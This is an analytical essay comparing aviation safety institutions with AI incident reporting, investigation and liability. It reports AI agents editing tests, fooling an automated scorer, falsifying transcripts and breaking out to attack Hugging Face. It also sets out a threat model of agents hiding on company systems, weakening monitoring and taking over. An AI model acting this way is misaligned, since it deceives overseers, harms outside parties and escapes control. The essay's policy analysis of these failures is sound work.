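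OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, to arrive in a single sudden step. In that case, developers could only practice by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it held back its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this gradual release iterative deployment.

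This argument holds only if each model resembles the last closely enough for lessons to transfer and somebody notices the failures. The evidence from the long-running model is mixed. Limited internal use revealed the model's behavior before it did much harm, but the tests OpenAI had built from experience with earlier models missed it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a theory of safety that favors releasing products.

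Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, offers a better reply because he accepts more of the problem. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees that powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity and that the critical try has to succeed. But he argues that developers can learn useful things before that try by building and studying small examples of the feared failures. In his view, no foreseeable method of building AI requires a leap from weak systems to very strong ones, since developers can keep training a model as its abilities grow. He also thinks they can study deception before it becomes dangerous and, if they solve it, observe whatever problems come next.

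Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems provide information, but he and Christiano disagree about whether that information will still apply at the critical level. Christiano's view depends on early, survivable versions of the dangerous behavior appearing, and the 2026 break-in is evidence that some do.

But Christiano's reply gives only limited reassurance about safety. He expects companies to be able to sell valuable products without solving the problem, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder, though not the scientific one. OpenAI's handling of the break-in fits that worry, since its staff had several weeks of warnings. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the possibility that progress will be gradual until AI can do research by itself, and then jump, in which case lessons from the gradual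 period might no longer apply.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the break-in, fears it may be the last clear warning. In a personal commentary published after METR's report, she compared it with cheating from about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She judged the break-in more than halfway from that cheating to AI agents taking over, beginning with the company that runs them. Another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden, lasting presence on a company's computers, where they could weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models. She expected agents to be able to do this within about six months, but not to be able to take over the world by then.

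The warning might be the last. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they left a record that people could read. Agents trying to fool people could leave much less evidence. Cotra also worries that companies might cover up such problems.

Her argument depends on the trend continuing and on agents starting to pursue lasting influence instead of a high score. It doesn't require a sudden leap in intelligence, so its premises are easier to accept than Yudkowsky's. The trend is based on a comparison of two moments six months apart. The July test was also unusual, because OpenAI had removed its normal safeguards and set tasks that nobody could complete. The six months she allowed end in early 2027.

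Every AI failure so far has met the condition of limited damage, but nobody can show that failures of much more capable models will. If Yudkowsky is right about those models, developers cannot learn the most important requirement from accidents. They would have to derive it by analysis beforehand, as aircraft manufacturers do for failures too rare to test, but the engineers who analyzed the Comet, MCAS and the Therac-25 all made serious mistakes.

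### Robotaxis repeat one another's failures

Self-driving cars meet most of the physical conditions. Cameras and logs record every crash, a single failure harms few people, and the company can update the software in its whole fleet. But self-driving cars lack aviation's institutions, so they show what happens when the physical conditions hold without those institutions.

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, failed to detect her underneath it, and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, and General Motors eventually shut the company down. Eight months later, a car run by its competitor Waymo hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and scraped five parked vehicles with the barrier hooked to it.

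Bauranov, in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, argues that robotaxis have kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets because no company has to learn from another's crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of cars that share a design, but it cannot tell every operator to check for a dangerous behavior seen in one operator's cars. Its crash-reporting order excludes near misses, and companies have no confidential way to report them. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, wants the agency to be able to name an unsafe behavior, set a deadline, and let each company choose a fix.

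The same maneuver in two companies' cars may have had different causes, so an order based on the Cruise crash might not have prevented the Waymo one, but it would have made Waymo test for the behavior. The overall safety record doesn't show how much this matters. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026, which Bauranov calls somewhat better than human drivers. At the US rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had 2.2 deaths over that distance, a difference too small to show that Waymo's cars are safer.

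An order that names a behavior would suit AI well, because incidents that METR documented at major developers suggest that competing models have similar faults even though they differ internally.

### Reporting and investigation

The six institutional conditions drawn from the aviation cases are mostly missing for AI.

| Condition in aviation | Advanced AI at the end of 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
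| Investigators are separate from the manufacturer and the regulator | One outside inquiry into the break-in, which needed OpenAI's consent | Partly holds |
| People can report mistakes without punishment | No equivalent of NASA's reporting system | Does not hold |
| The evidence survives | Developers have detailed transcripts, but agents falsified some, and companies choose what outsiders see | Partly holds |
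| Findings reach competitors | Some companies publish reports, and several have agreed to share threats | Partly holds |
| Somebody can order a change to every machine | No US agency can | Does not hold |
| Owners lose money when anyone's machine fails | One developer's failure does not ground its competitors' models | Does not hold |

The agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the details of its use are unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members decided early on not to compete over safety. Under this proposal, users of any AI product could press a button to report a dangerous answer to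 the company and the joint body.

Governments first have to decide which events to collect reports on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, reports that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. It counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents. That summer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by an expert group convened by California's governor, recommended a system for reporting harmful events and advised lawmakers to choose reporting thresholds that fit the purpose of the rule. The threshold in the state's later law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

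OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons. Citing these gaps, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, makes seven recommendations:

- Require companies to report near misses, the equivalent of the 737 upset near Richmond in 1996.
- Include failures during training, testing and internal use.
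- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to establish which agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked several days before OpenAI told it whose agents had done it.
- Specify which data developers must keep, as the FAA did for flight recorders in 1997.
- Pilot safe harbors, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
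- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

These proposals would supply most of the first half of a revision cycle. None of them would let an agency order other developers to correct the same fault, as aviation regulators do through airworthiness directives.

The proposal for an AI version of the NTSB has the same gap. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency* (2026) reported the proposal in September, after the break-in. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so, unlike METR, it does not need a manufacturer's permission. But its recommendations are not binding. In February 2026 the NTSB complained that a bill written after the Washington midair collision left out many of them, including a requirement for collision-warning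 equipment. The FAA can at least turn such recommendations into orders. An AI investigator would have no equivalent regulator to send its recommendations to unless Congress created one as well.

Many bodies are investigating the break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four states acting individually. They warn that an inquiry focused on how the models behaved could help the company defend itself by overlooking management's decisions. Aviation's experience supports this warning, since the MAX investigators had to examine Boeing's schedule and its messages to the FAA as well as the software. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, likewise asks the government to evaluate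 systemic failures with regulation in mind. However, most of the listed inquiries are looking for violations of law, whereas an accident investigator's only purpose is to prevent the next accident.

Advanced AI may have outside auditors before it has accident investigators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. An audit checks a company's practices before anything goes wrong, and its value depends on who chooses the auditors and what they are allowed to see. Altman has said that independent federal auditing "makes a lot of sense". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. This would be a safer version of the arrangement at Boeing, where the manufacturer's own employees checked the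 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

### Should a report count against the company that files it?

A company that reports a near miss gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it information they would not otherwise have. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that developers will withhold information unless the law protects them from liability arising from their participation. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they report in good faith.

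Many politicians want more liability. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee investigating OpenAI, summed up his view at a September 30 hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI for an injunction against unauthorized access to other people's computers. Amodei also opposes broad protection from liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that liability alone is not enough.

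These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the law can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. Aviation does this with pilots' reports to NASA. Similarly, under US law, people who sue over a crash cannot use the NTSB's conclusions about its cause as evidence, but they can still sue using evidence they gather themselves.

The distinction is harder to apply to AI when only the company knows what happened. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, so prosecutors had evidence that did not come from OpenAI. If an agent escapes inside a company and harms nobody outside, the company's report may be the only evidence, and protecting it could amount to immunity. That may be acceptable for near misses, which regulators would probably never hear about otherwise, but it would not be justified for incidents that injure people outside the company, since those usually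 come to light anyway.

### Two months between models

In September 2026, *AI #185*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as new models. Both companies released successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A correction like the A320's, which took 29 days, would fit within that interval of about two months. At that pace, the 132 days between the two MAX crashes would span about two generations of models, and the MAX's 20-month grounding would span about ten.

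Some of these releases may be closer to a light modification of an aircraft than to a new one. AI can also speed up investigation, as it did when copies of a model read most of the transcripts for METR. But METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so the developer would often have replaced the model before the findings came out. Rules take even longer to change, and the FAA needed more than two decades to revise its main rule on system failures. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as very slow. The condition that lessons arrive before the design changes therefore does not hold for AI.

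A developer could restore it by slowing down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the decision, but in most of the engineering cases the standard rose only after a failure.

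Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. For comparison, OpenAI took 22 days after the June 27 alert to discover that its agents had broken out and attacked another company.

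Amodei and a group of AI forecasters disagree about how much the delay achieves. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The forecasters' response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimates that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

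Both could be right, since Amodei is considering how much the delay hurts Anthropic and the forecasters are estimating how much it changes the timeline. The forecasters expect waiting periods to have a larger effect. They estimate that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait by about two months. These are medians of very wide ranges. The group favors pausing AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown, but Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

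Six weeks is enough time to fix weaknesses that Anthropic already knows about, but it is less useful for finding unknown ones. Investigators took eight years to find the fault in the 737 rudder. Amodei said the company would postpone training again if necessary, but Anthropic alone decides whether the model meets its new standard.
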